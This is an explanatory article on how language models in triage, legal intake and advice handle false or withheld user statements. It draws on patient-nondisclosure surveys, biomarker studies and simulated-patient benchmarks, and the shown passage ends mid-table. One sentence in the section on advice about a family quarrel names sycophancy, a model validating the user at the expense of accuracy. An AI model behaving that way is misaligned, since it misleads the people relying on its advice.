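# Language Models Working from Inputs Their Own Users Have Falsified

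## What counts as falsified input, and where it enters a system

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Hospitals, law offices, charities and private individuals use these models to write up what someone has told them, to give advice, or to triage people (sort them by how urgently they need help). In most of these uses, the model has little to go on except self-report, which is what a person says about themselves rather than what a test, record or witness shows.

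Falsified input is information that a user gives a system knowing that it is untrue or that it misleads by omission. Most of the research on it comes from medicine, where a false answer can injure the person who gave it.

### A constructed case: the man with chest pain

In a constructed example, a man arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The hospital runs a triage assistant, a language model that questions people on arrival, ranks them by urgency and passes a short note to the nurse. It asks what medicines he takes. He says he takes only a daily blood-pressure tablet. He also took sildenafil (Viagra), an erectile-dysfunction drug, the evening before, but he is too embarrassed to mention it.

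His answer matters because the staff may next give him nitroglycerin, which relieves attacks of angina, the chest pain of a heart short of blood, according to the label for Pfizer's *NITROSTAT*. Nitroglycerin is a nitrate, a type of drug that widens the blood vessels by raising the level of nitric oxide in the body. Sildenafil strengthens the effect of nitric oxide. Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator, warned in *Viagra Reminder* (2001) that taking sildenafil with a nitrate can cause a steep and possibly life-threatening fall in blood pressure.

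For this reason, Rao (2025), in the American guideline on heart attacks and related emergencies (*2025 ACC AHA Guideline for Management of ACS*), advises against nitrates within 12 hours of avanafil, 24 hours of sildenafil or vardenafil, and 48 hours of tadalafil, all drugs of the same class. Staff who knew about the sildenafil could treat the man in other ways. Medsafe listed aspirin and morphine among the alternatives, and Rao notes that studies have not shown that pain relief improves these patients' outcomes, so without the nitrate he would probably lose some comfort and not much else.

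The combination's rate of serious harm is less clear than the warnings suggest. *New pharmacological agents and novel cardiovascular pharmacotherapy strategies in 2024* reviews a study by Trolle Lagerros and colleagues of 5,710 Swedish men with heart disease who had received at least two prescriptions for each type of drug. Death and heart attack were more common among men who had both, but few of these events occurred in the 28 days after a pharmacy dispensed the erectile-dysfunction drug. A prescription registry cannot show who took both drugs on the same day, and these men were on planned treatment, not in an emergency. The man in the example might well be fine, but the guideline's rule exists because the combination could harm him.

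### Lies, half-truths and honest mistakes

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has given the guards accurate information even though he lied.

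Under this definition, a speaker can lie only to someone they take to be a person. Nobody can lie to a goldfish or a robot, though people can lie to one another through a machine, for instance by giving false answers to a bank's ATM. The man with chest pain would therefore be lying if he expected a nurse to read his answer, but not if he thought only a program would see it, even though his blood pressure would fall just as far in both cases. The term "falsified input" avoids this problem because whether an input counts as falsified depends on what the user knows, not on who he thinks will read it.

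Concealment means deliberately withholding or denying a relevant fact. Only some concealment is lying. On the traditional definition, silence is not lying because it involves no statement, and a true remark chosen to mislead is not lying either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She truthfully answers that her ex has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him last night. An attentive listener could notice that Mary never answered the question, a clue that a flat "no" would not have given.

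Exaggeration is reporting a real problem as worse than it is. Malingering is inventing symptoms, or grossly exaggerating them, for an outside gain such as money, drugs or leave. The American psychiatric manual defines it similarly, but *Malingering in the Emergency Setting* points out that the manual's coding suggests it is not itself a diagnosis. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* lists sick leave first among the motives, followed by social security benefits and insurance claims. People with factitious disorder also feign illness, but they do it to be patients. The man with chest pain has real pain, which he neither invents nor exaggerates, but he is hiding something at his own risk to spare himself embarrassment.

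Some illnesses can look like deceit. People with functional neurological disorder, for example, can have weakness or seizures that they do not produce on purpose. *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder* describes strong evidence from clinical practice that these patients are not feigning. It adds that deliberate exaggeration may be more common in legal disputes, where the court ultimately decides whether any exaggeration was conscious.

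And plenty of wrong answers have no motive at all. Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSim*, collect the ordinary causes: people forget when a symptom began, merge two episodes into one, lack the medical words, fear the worst, ramble, or arrive convinced by something they read online. One study they cite checked patients' memories of having had a stroke against brain scans, and recall picked up 17.4% of the strokes. (Some strokes pass unnoticed, so forgetting is only part of the explanation.)

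A man may take sildenafil without knowing it, and so deny it in good faith. In May 2026, the FDA's *Erectus Plus may be harmful due to hidden drug ingredients* reported that a sexual-enhancement product sold online contained sildenafil and tadalafil, neither of which was on the label. Physicians may also never ask about the drug. For *Prehospital consideration of sildenafil nitrate interactions* (1999), researchers monitored 76 conversations between paramedics and the physicians directing them. The physicians ordered nitrates in 56 cases and did not ask about sildenafil in any of them.

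The same drug can therefore go missing from the man's medicine list in several ways:

| What happens | Does he mean to mislead? | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|---|
| He took sildenafil and says he takes nothing else | Yes | A false statement |
| He took it and skips the question | Yes | A visible gap |
| He took it and says "my doctor has me on one tablet" | Yes | A true statement that hides the fact |
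| He took it and has forgotten | No | A false statement |
| He took a supplement that secretly contained it | No | A false statement |
| He took it and nobody asks about medicines | No | A gap that nobody notices |

A nurse who trusts the list may give the nitrate in all six cases.

### Pollution and deficit

Intent matters a good deal in deciding who is liable for the harm. Courts in many places recognise contributory negligence, an injured person's own carelessness, which can reduce or bar their claim. The hospital's lawyers could argue this against the man who hid his sildenafil, but they would have very little basis for arguing it against the man whose supplement was mislabelled.

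The model, though, receives only words. A more useful division for accuracy is therefore between information pollution, meaning false statements added to the system's information, and information deficit, meaning true and relevant facts missing from it. Philosophers similarly distinguish being ignorant of Estonia's capital from mistakenly thinking it is Riga, and some hold that keeping a person ignorant is not deceiving them.

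The man's answer does both kinds of damage, because it removes the sildenafil and puts "no other medicines" in its place. This is worse than a blank, which would be more likely to prompt a follow-up question.

Researchers can measure these effects with a simulated patient, a language model that plays a patient to test another model. In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) gave theirs a script for each case. In a case of positional vertigo, a harmless kind of dizziness, a script for fabrication might have the patient report slurred speech and blurred vision, which point towards a small stroke. A script for withholding might have the patient hide how briefly each dizzy spell lasted. Five models that were current in early 2026 then each questioned the patient and named a diagnosis, and another model compared each diagnosis with the ground truth, the known facts of the case.

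Luo and colleagues class both fabrication and honest misconception as pollution, but fabrication reduced accuracy more. Average accuracy fell by 22.4 percentage points when patients fabricated, and by 10.3 points when patients with mistaken beliefs about their illness denied findings outright. Vague or incoherent speech caused no significant loss. The models had no access to the patients' motives, so the gap must come from the content of what they said. The invented symptoms in these scripts point towards a particular wrong disease, while honest mistakes are not chosen to do this. That is probably the main way intent affects accuracy, since a person who means to mislead can choose a falsehood that fits. He can also repeat it when asked again, whereas an honest person will often correct himself if asked a better question.

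Honest confusion can also make diagnosis less accurate. Mansouri and colleagues also used simulated patients, and added a program that checked each medical claim against the patient's record and sent invented ones back for rewriting. The patients were forgetful, frightened or confused, and some withheld things out of shame, but they did not make up symptoms. Diagnostic accuracy still fell by 15 to 25 points across seven models. All seven were openly downloadable and several were small, and the small ones lost more accuracy. The confusion affected what patients could report as well as how they spoke, since a patient who cannot say whether the pain began on Tuesday or last week cannot give the doctor a fact the doctor needs.

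### Three places a statement can go

A system that summarises puts the statement into a record. The man's answer might become the line "Medicines: one blood-pressure tablet, no others". That line leaves out the provenance, which is where the information came from. "Patient says he takes no others" would remind the nurse that nobody has checked. To catch the falsehood, someone has to compare the line with a separate source or ask him again. A pharmacy record would show the sildenafil if he got it on prescription, but not if a friend gave it to him. The nurse may have other records, but those have gaps too. *Computerized history-taking improves data quality for clinical decision-making* reports that 26 of 410 chest-pain patients told a computer questionnaire they had taken their own nitroglycerin before any care arrived. Hospital records mentioned nitroglycerin for only 16 of those 26.

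Legal intake works the same way. Suppose a tenant falsely tells a law office's assistant that her landlord never sent written notice, and the assistant's summary goes into her file as fact. Her lawyer could catch the error early by asking to see her post and emails. Otherwise the landlord's lawyer will catch it by producing the notice in court. Unlike a hospital, a lawsuit has an opposing side with good reason to look for such errors.

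A system that gives advice uses the statement as a premise. Suppose the nurse asks a second model what to give for the pain. The patient has angina and his medicine list shows nothing that interacts with nitrates, so the model suggests nitroglycerin. This advice is dangerous, but rereading the reasoning will not reveal the danger because every step is sound. The model would have to treat the medicine list as an assumption and have someone ask about the class of drugs that includes Viagra before recommending a nitrate. Relias Media's *Address Viagra risks during triage* already advises nurses to ask specifically about Viagra, prescribed or not, and warns that patients may be reluctant to admit taking it. Asking about sexual-enhancement supplements too might identify the man who took one without knowing what was in it.

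Falsified input is harder to correct when a user wants advice on a quarrel. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his sister was wrong to stop speaking to him, and leaves out the money he borrowed from her and never repaid. No test or record settles the matter, and the sister is not in the conversation. The chatbot can only prompt him for her side, and he can leave the money out again. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy, makes this worse, but even a model without it would have only his account.

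A triage system uses the patient's statement to set a place in a queue. The man's denial about his tablets hardly affects his place, since chest pain puts him near the front either way. The lie does harm later, when the medicine list reaches the people who treat him. Lies about severity do change the order of the queue. Someone who exaggerates moves up and pushes another person back, while someone who plays down his pain loses his turn. Detecting either lie requires taking a measurement, such as a heart tracing or a blood-pressure reading, or reassessing the people still waiting.

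A housing charity that ranks requests for emergency help has the same difficulty. An applicant writes that the landlord will change the locks tomorrow, when the real date is three weeks away. A caseworker who asks for the eviction letter will find out. If nobody asks, another family moves down the list and can't know why, so no complaint reveals the mistake.

### How to read a lie detector's results

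A system might also try to detect false statements directly from their wording. Such a detector is judged on its sensitivity, the share of false statements it flags, and its specificity, the share of true statements it does not flag. Neither figure is useful alone, because a detector that flags every statement has perfect sensitivity.

A nurse cannot judge from either figure how far to trust a particular warning. She needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged statements that really are false. This depends heavily on the base rate, the share of statements or people in a group that have the property sought, before any test. Where almost everyone is honest, most of the people flagged by even a good detector will be honest, because there are so many of them to misjudge. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* cites malingering rates from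 about 5% in clinical samples to over 50% in forensic ones. The same detector could therefore be right in most of its alarms in a forensic assessment but wrong in most of them in an ordinary clinic.

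## What patients hide, exaggerate and deny, to clinicians and to machines

Nobody has a good estimate of how often patients in an ordinary clinic give false answers, partly because people who mislead their doctors have little reason to admit it. A rule of thumb from medical folklore is to double the drinking a patient reports and halve the exercise. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) reports an attempt to improve on this by asking patients directly, in two online surveys of American adults.

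In March 2015, researchers surveyed 2,011 people, with an average age of 36, through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. That November, they surveyed 2,499 people aged 50 or over through a commercial web panel. The researchers asked both groups whether they had "ever avoided telling" a doctor, nurse or other caregiver each of seven things. In the younger sample, 81.1% said they had withheld at least one, compared with 61.4% in the older sample.

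| What people had avoided telling a clinician | Younger sample | Older sample |
|---|---|---|
| They disagreed with the recommendation | 45.7% | 31.4% |
| They did not understand the instructions | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| They had an unhealthy diet | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| They did not take a prescription as instructed | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| They did not exercise, or not regularly | 22.2% | 21.6% |
| They took a certain medicine | 15.5% | 10.4% |
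| They took someone else's prescription medicine | 13.9% | 8.8% |

The two most common items are not secrets about the body. A patient who nods at instructions she has not understood is not reporting a false symptom, but her doctor will wrongly expect her to follow the plan. The item closest to the case of the man with chest pain is deliberately not mentioning a medicine, which about one person in seven had done in the younger sample and one in ten in the older.

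People ticked their reasons for each thing they had withheld. The most common was not wanting to be judged or lectured, at 81.8% in the younger sample and 64.1% in the older (the survey did not offer this answer when people had withheld disagreement or confusion). The next most common was not wanting to hear how bad the habit was for them, followed by embarrassment. Many also did not want to take up more of the clinician's time. In about a third of cases, people ticked "I didn't think it mattered". Leaving out a fact because it seems irrelevant is not concealment, so the headline figures include some people who never meant to mislead anyone.

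Those figures also come from non-random samples, both made up of people who answer online surveys for money or reward points. The word "ever" covers a lifetime, so a woman who hid her diet from a doctor once, twenty years ago, counts the same as a woman who does it at every visit. AJMC's *Most Patients Have Held Back the Truth From Doctors, JAMA Results Show* reports that Arthur Elstein made this objection in an editorial published alongside the study. Levy and colleagues, by contrast, suspected the figures were too low, because people who hide things from doctors may hide them from researchers too.

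The percentages are also shares of everyone who answered, including people who had never taken anyone else's medicine and so had nothing to hide. Among those who had, the share who kept quiet about it must be higher than 13.9%, possibly much higher. So the surveys show that withholding is common over a lifetime, but a nurse can't use them to estimate what share of today's answers are false.

In both samples, women, younger people and people in worse health were more likely to have withheld something. Levy and colleagues worry that the patients who most need good care are the most likely to compromise it. That may be right, but sick people also see more doctors, which gives them more chances to withhold something and so to answer yes when asked if they ever have.

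In *Lying to your doctor*, O'Connor and Frias (2025) asked 158 Americans aged 18 to 35 and 149 aged 60 to 93 how often they had lied to a doctor in the past year about exercise, diet, alcohol, drugs and smoking. More than half of each group said they had lied about exercise and diet. The two groups reported lying about exercise, diet and alcohol at similar rates, but the younger adults were more likely to report lying about drugs and smoking.

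O'Connor and Frias suggest that younger people grew up with more stigma around smoking and care more about how others see them. Differences in drug use may also explain part of the age gap on drugs. Participants with nothing to lie about were supposed to tick "not applicable", but the drug comparison kept 281 of the 307 participants, far more than are likely to use drugs. Many non-users probably ticked "never" instead, which would widen the gap if more of them were old.

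### Silence about danger

Levy's respondents also answered questions about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault, which *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) analysed separately. Of those who had experienced at least one of the four, 47.5% of the younger sample and 40.0% of the older had kept at least one from a clinician. Abuse had the highest rate of nondisclosure in both samples, at about 42% of those who had experienced it. Of those who had had suicidal thoughts, 37.8% of the younger sample and 37.0% of the older had hidden them.

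Embarrassment was the most common reason, but people also worried more about the consequences than they did with everyday matters such as diet. In more than half of cases they did not want the information in their medical record, compared with about a third for everyday matters. In more than half they also wanted to avoid a difficult next step, such as taking antidepressants or seeing a therapist. Victims of abuse may have even more to lose. *Many Patients Hide Life-threatening Issues From Clinicians* (Devitt, 2019) reports a Texas physician's view that many victims fear losing custody of their children if they report a violent partner.

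People who have not mentioned suicidal thoughts may still be at risk of suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed such thoughts. The studies covered about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. Only 41% of those who died had expressed suicidal thoughts earlier. The figure was 46% among current and former psychiatric patients and 22% in other settings, including primary care, prisons and the military.

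Some of the other 59% may have been telling the truth. Suicidal thoughts can come and go over short periods, and many of these studies recorded them once and then followed people for years. A man who truthfully said no in March may have become suicidal in October. Others may never have been asked clearly, since most of the studies did not use a structured method of asking. The studies' figures also ranged from 0% to 97%, so the average is rough.

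A better test of concealment is a question whose true answer cannot change from yes to no. Ros, Ballard and colleagues (2025) used one in *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure*. Their children's hospital in Chicago asks every patient aged 10 or over, "Have you ever tried to kill yourself?" Staff repeated the question in about 500 later screenings of 339 young people who had once said yes. In 140 of those screenings, the answer was no.

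The researchers read the charts and found that 26 of the 140 denials were true and the original yes had been the mistake. Some of these patients had planned an attempt or obtained the means but had not gone through with it, and in other cases someone had misunderstood the question or recorded the answer wrongly. In another 40 cases staff assessed the patient anyway, often because they knew the history. After the remaining 74 denials, nobody looked further into the risk of suicide.

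In those 74 cases, 93% of the denials came during visits for a medical problem, compared with 62% of the original disclosures. A teenager with a broken wrist may not want to reopen the subject. But in 35 of the cases, nobody documented a risk assessment after the first disclosure, so some patients may have learned that telling the truth brought no response. The missing assessments also make the count of 74 less certain. Ros and colleagues identified a mistaken yes only where a specialist had examined the patient, so some of the first disclosures in those 35 cases may have been mistakes.

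Drug researchers call this kind of reversal recanting. *Assessment of rates of recanting and hair testing as a biological measure* cites the suggestion that misunderstanding, forgetting and carelessness explain it more often than deliberate distortion does. People seem less likely to forget a suicide attempt than a drug they tried once at a party.

Some people cannot report their state accurately because they have stopped noticing it. Many of the patients interviewed for *Deterioration in mental health* said they hid or minimised their distress as they got worse. A few had ignored their symptoms for so long that they no longer knew how they were, and ended up in hospital. If one of them had told a triage assistant that she was fine, she would have been mistaken rather than hiding something.

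### What urine tests and pill bottles show

Laboratory tests can check some of what patients say. The body turns nicotine into cotinine, which shows up in urine. *A comparison of self-reported to cotinine-detected smoking status among adults in Georgia* (the country) compared 1,901 people's answers with their urine tests. Among those whose cotinine levels indicated smoking, 83% of the men but only 39% of the women admitted it. Few people who tested negative said they smoked. The most likely explanation for the gap between men and women is that smoking is more shameful for women in Georgia.

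Studies of drug use in Iran suggest the same. *Validity of self-reported substance use* asked 607 people in a research cohort about the past 72 hours. Of those whose urine contained opium, 39.4% admitted using it. The figure was 20% for methadone, 10% for cannabis and zero for amphetamine. *The validity of self-reported drug use with urine test* also found that many drug users in north-western Iran denied their use, while non-users answered truthfully. The researchers contrast this with an earlier study among Turkmen in the north, who use opium as a traditional medicine without stigma. There, self-report identified 93% of users. The two populations must differ in other ways, but a gap that large fits the idea that people are more willing to admit drug use when their community accepts it.

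Studies that compare patients' answers with test results often report how frequently the two agree, which can make the answers look more reliable than they are. *Self-reported and Point-of-Care Biomarkers of Substance Use Measures Among Older Adults*, which covered people with HIV in poorer countries, found that self-reported unhealthy drinking agreed with a urine marker 81.7% of the time. But if most people do not drink and say so, agreement will be high even when many drinkers deny drinking. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.3 for alcohol, where 1 would be perfect. Not all of the mismatch is dishonesty, because the marker detects any recent drinking and a moderate drinker can truthfully deny drinking too much.

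The tests are sometimes wrong too. *Investigating the added value of biomarkers compared with self-reported smoking* found that, in a British cohort, 19% of young people with a smoker's cotinine level said they did not smoke, and only 36% of those who said they smoked daily had a smoker's cotinine level. Some of the others may have been bragging, but the test probably missed many real smokers.

Timing explains many of the other conflicts between self-reports and tests. *Prevalence and Misreporting of Illicit Drug Use* reports that at dance music festivals in Sweden, more people tested positive for drugs than admitted using them, while in Belgium the reverse was true. Its test could detect cannabis for only up to six hours, so some Belgians who admitted using it may have tested negative because they had used it earlier. The Belgians may also have been franker. *Comparison of Self-Reported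 Substance Use with Outcomes of Urine Testing*, a study of African men who have sex with men, asked about use further back than its urine tests could detect.

Some groups also mostly tell the truth. In *Agreement between nicotine metabolites in blood and self-reported smoking status*, a Dutch study, people's answers about smoking usually matched their blood tests. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* describes American research which concluded that most people aged 12 to 25 reported recent marijuana and cocaine use accurately. The same review describes several community surveys in which tests found considerably more cocaine and heroin use than people had admitted. So there is no single rate of lying about drugs that a hospital could apply to its own patients.

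Researchers use electronic monitors, usually bottle caps that record each opening, to check whether people take their medicine. In *Adherence to home fortification with micronutrient powders in Kenyan pre-school children*, families were supposed to give a child 30 sachets of a nutrient powder over 30 days. 83.9% of families reported giving at least 24, but the figure from the electronic monitors was 60.6%. Counting the leftover sachets gave an even higher figure than the families' reports, 86.3%, perhaps because a family can easily throw a sachet away.

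*Adherence to Oral Chemotherapy in Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia during Maintenance Therapy*, a review of leukaemia treatment in young patients, found 14 publications that used both subjective and objective measures of adherence. Most showed more missed treatment by the objective measure. Even patients with a serious illness, who have strong medical reasons to be accurate, evidently do not always give reliable answers.

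Pill monitors can also give a false picture of what patients take. *Examining assumptions regarding valid electronic monitoring of medication therapy* followed kidney transplant patients and found that the recorded openings often did not match the doses they took. A woman who fills a weekly pillbox every Sunday opens the monitored bottle once a week, so she appears to have skipped six days. Self-reports and monitor records can also disagree because they cover different periods. In *Motivational Interviewing Counseling to Increase Endocrine Therapy Adherence in Diverse Patients*, of the women who reported taking their tablets reliably, 31% fell short according to the monitor. But they were describing the previous fortnight, and the monitoring ran for a year, so a woman could have described those two weeks accurately and missed doses at other times.

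No urine test can confirm malingering as one can confirm smoking, so the rates given earlier, from about 5% in clinical samples to over 50% in forensic ones, are much less certain than the figures for smoking. Assessors usually rely on their own judgement or on tests designed to catch feigning. A suspicious score may show that someone did not answer in earnest, but it does not show why. The rate also depends on what an assessor counts as "gross" exaggeration, since including everyone who embellishes a real injury gives a far higher rate than including only people who invent one. It is still reasonable to expect more feigning where money or liberty is at stake, so the difference between the settings deserves more trust than the exact percentages.

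### Exaggerating to get in, playing down to stay out

People also overstate their problems to get ordinary care. British general practices must now offer an online form where patients can describe a problem and ask for help. For *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions* (2026), Archer, Kessler and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners and 21 patients with anxiety or depression around Bristol in 2023. Some practitioners said that patients exaggerated their symptoms to be seen sooner, and some patients said they chose particular words for the same purpose.

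One woman said that she had to "kind of bend it" to make the form work, and that writing "I'm having a hard time" seemed to get her an appointment. That may well have been true, so it is hard to call it exaggeration. But she had learned that the practice responded to the phrase, and once patients learn this, the practice can no longer infer much from it.

Patients who know how the form works may exaggerate, but most of the practitioners also described some who wrote so little that staff could not tell whether the case was urgent and might underestimate the danger. This can happen when people struggle to put their feelings into words.

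*I wish they heard my story rather than my conditions* (Dorata, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 people aged 18 to 26 about their mental health assessments in the UK. One man had put 10 on every scale because he feared that a lower score would not qualify him for support. He also said that he could not put a number on how he felt, so honest scores might not have been informative either. A woman described "lying through my teeth" about her risk because she expected the truth to get her admitted to hospital. A third participant, a Black man, held back because he was afraid of confirming a stereotype.

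Twelve volunteers cannot show how common any of this is. They do make the incentives clear, though. People overstate need when need earns them a service, and they understate danger when danger could cost them their freedom. Many assessments ask about both, so one patient could inflate the first page of a questionnaire and play down the second, and a system that adjusted all her answers in the same direction would make one of the pages worse. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of TikTok posts, also found that avoiding hospital was the most prominent reason for hiding symptoms. Some of the people posting said they regretted having been honest. (People who post about a bad experience in hospital are not a fair sample of patients either.)

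### Whether people tell a machine more

Survey researchers have long favoured self-completed questionnaires for sensitive subjects because they expect people to admit more when no interviewer is watching. AJMC reports that Elstein, in his editorial on the Levy surveys, proposed the same remedy for medicine, suggesting that an "impersonal survey instrument" might be a first step towards fixing the problem the surveys had found. The surveys gave this idea some support, since thousands of people had disclosed online what they had kept from their doctors. But they disclosed it to researchers who would never treat them, which is safer than putting it on a form that goes to their own clinic.

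Patients are divided on whether they would be more honest in writing or in conversation. O'Connor and Frias asked participants to imagine two check-ups. In one, the doctor asks all the questions aloud. In the other, the patient first writes down any concerns in a survey and the doctor then raises them. Of the participants, 37% said writing first would make them more honest, 24% said talking would, and 37% expected no difference. Younger adults leaned further towards writing. These answers are predictions about an imaginary appointment, and people may not be good at predicting when they will lie.

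Interviews with people who have used such forms offer some support. One patient in the study by Archer and colleagues said of sensitive problems that "writing it is easier than saying it". *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* (Murphy, Salisbury and colleagues, 2022) tested a form that patients filled in online before seeing a doctor. The form worked best for people who were comfortable with technology and had hidden concerns or worries about the appointment. A human clinician read the answers in both studies, so they show that writing can help, but not whether talking to a machine does.

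Experiments on cheating suggest that people may lie more to machines than to humans. O'Connor and Frias cite Cohn and colleagues (2022), who found that adults were more likely to cheat in a game when dealing with a machine than with a human. They also cite Nieken and Walther (2024), whose participants were more likely to choose a dishonest message when sending it by text than when speaking on a video call. In research on everyday lying, however, people told more lies in person than through technology or in writing. That could be because people are more honest in writing, or because they do more of their talking face to face.

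The most direct evidence on how people describe symptoms to chatbots comes from an experiment by Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues, published in *Nature Health* and described in the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026). They asked 500 people to write reports of an unusual headache and flu-like symptoms. Some believed that a doctor would read their reports, and others that an AI chatbot would.

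The reports meant for the chatbot were less useful for judging urgency and about a tenth shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6. Most of the symptoms were imaginary, which might make people careless, but the difference also appeared among participants who had such symptoms at the time.

Twenty-seven characters is only about five words, but "began suddenly an hour ago" would fit and could change the triage decision. Kunde suggests that people expect an AI to match them to a standard pattern and miss what is particular about them. The university also mentions distrust of the machine's diagnostic ability and worries about privacy. These explanations are plausible, but a difference in length and usefulness does not show which is right. The participants were also writing reports rather than conversing, and a real chatbot could ask for missing details.

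### Topic, stigma, privacy and effort

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people mislead for different reasons, and talking to a machine instead of a clinician affects some of those reasons more than others.

Hardly anyone is ashamed of a headache or the flu, so participants in the Würzburg experiment had little to gain from the absence of a human listener. The experiment could show only what is lost when people describe symptoms to a machine. Participants gave less detail, but nothing in the university's account suggests that anyone invented a symptom. Elstein's proposal concerned facts that people are embarrassed to say aloud. Both could be right, in which case patients would disclose more drug use to a chatbot than to a clinician but describe their headaches in less detail.

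If a machine can make patients more truthful, it can help most where they fear stigma. The women in Georgia who denied smoking were probably worried about what someone would think of them, and a program has no opinion of them. But the absence of a person can also make patients less open. One woman interviewed by Dorata and colleagues said she would not have opened up on certain points without seeing her assessor's face. A man in the same study, however, said he would be less truthful about self-harm face to face, because he did not want to end up in an emergency department.

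*Non-disclosing youth* found that young people who had told a mental health professional about suicidal thoughts tended to have a stronger working relationship with their latest therapist. They may have disclosed because they already trusted the therapist, or come to trust the therapist because disclosing went well. If trust came first, a chatbot that patients use only once, on arriving at hospital, starts at a disadvantage. Those who had disclosed also held somewhat more stigmatising views of suicide than those who had not, so such views do not stop everyone from disclosing.

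A medical chatbot is rarely private. Some of the patients Archer and colleagues interviewed gave only limited information because they did not know whether a receptionist, a nurse or a doctor would read it. If the man with chest pain thought that only a program would see his answer, he might well type "Viagra". But the triage assistant is useful only because it passes his answer to the nurse, and an honest notice saying so might make him less willing to mention the drug.

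Promises of confidentiality may not solve this. In *Do privacy assurances work?*, Masters, Keith and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 611 people into six groups and asked them online about matters such as their weight, drinking, drug use and sex lives. One group saw no notice. The other five saw notices that promised privacy, explained the benefit of accurate answers, warned of the risk of inaccurate ones, or combined the privacy promise with one of the other two. Afterwards, participants reviewed their answers and rated how far each was over- or understated, on a scale running to 5 in either direction. The average correction was 0.47 with no notice, 0.62 with the privacy promise alone and 0.84 with the promise and the warning together.

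Masters and colleagues conclude that the notices made people lie more, perhaps by alerting them to a danger they had not been thinking about. The software also tracked each person's mouse, on the theory that a liar's hand starts towards the true answer and then turns away. People who saw the notices generally took longer to answer, which the researchers took as further evidence of lying.

Both results could have an explanation other than lying. Someone who has just read that accuracy matters may take longer to think about her weight and be more willing to correct it afterwards. The two measures also gave conflicting results, since men appeared less truthful when judged by mouse movements and women when judged by their own corrections. The study gives a good reason to test a privacy notice before relying on it, but it does not establish that such notices cause people to lie.

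The simplest part of the explanation for the Würzburg result may be that people who doubt a machine will use the details have less reason to make the effort of typing them. Some of the young people Dorata and colleagues interviewed said much the same about paper scales and standard questions, which bored them and put them off being honest. The indifference they sensed came from a human service with a checklist. A chatbot that seemed interested might do better than a bored clinician, though a tedious one might do worse than either.

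The remaining group is people who mislead to gain or avoid something. A mother who fears losing custody, or a patient who fears a locked ward, still has reason to mislead a machine if the answer ends up in the same file. Someone who inflates his scores to qualify for treatment might find it easier to do so with a machine, if the cheating that Cohn and colleagues saw in a game carries over to medicine. A hospital that installed a triage chatbot might therefore get both more honest answers about embarrassing subjects and more exaggeration from patients seeking treatment.

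This account fits the evidence, but none of these studies tested it directly. A simple experiment could do so. Researchers would randomly assign people to tell either a chatbot or a nurse about something a laboratory can check, such as smoking, and would tell half of each group that their answers will go into their medical records. If shame matters most, more people should admit to smoking when asked by the chatbot than by the nurse, in both halves. If people mainly fear the consequences, that difference should disappear among those told about the record.

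## How false and missing statements change a model's conclusions

### What goes wrong when nobody lies

Even honest people can get worse answers from a model than its test scores suggest. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 British adults imagined themselves in medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden, severe headache on a night out. They had to decide how urgently to seek help and name the conditions they had considered. Three randomly assigned groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, often a search engine.

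When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without a chatbot. The models alone judged urgency correctly 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without a chatbot.

The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now more than two years old. Newer models would probably do better with the full scenarios, but Bean and colleagues leave open whether real users would benefit.

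A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. So about 26 points of the 60-point drop occurred before the model made a correct suggestion, and at least 34 occurred afterwards, when people failed to pick the right condition from those the model had mentioned.

Only the first of these losses can come from what users told the model. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The model's inconsistency also caused some of the loss. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

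These participants had no reason to lie, though one seems to have withheld something on purpose to test whether the chatbot's suggestions fitted it. To measure the damage from lying, researchers therefore need to compare conversations with dishonest patients to the same kind of conversation with honest ones, not to an exam score.

### Seventeen kinds of patient

Luo and colleagues made this comparison in MedDialBench. They took 107 cases from practical medical exams and kept the 85 in which at least one of their five models could reach the right diagnosis by questioning a cooperative patient. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.5 Plus, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each could question the patient for up to 20 turns before naming a diagnosis. A sixth model, Claude Opus 4.5, played the patient, working from a list of 8 to 16 facts.

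The patient's behaviour could vary in five ways, each with a milder and an extreme form. With cooperative patients, the five models were right 78.8% of the time on average. The table shows how many percentage points each behaviour moved that average.

| What varied | Milder form | Change | Extreme form | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of the story | Occasional contradictions | −3.1 | Fabrication | −22.4 |
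| Beliefs about the illness | Partial understanding | −5.9 | Complete denial | −10.3 |
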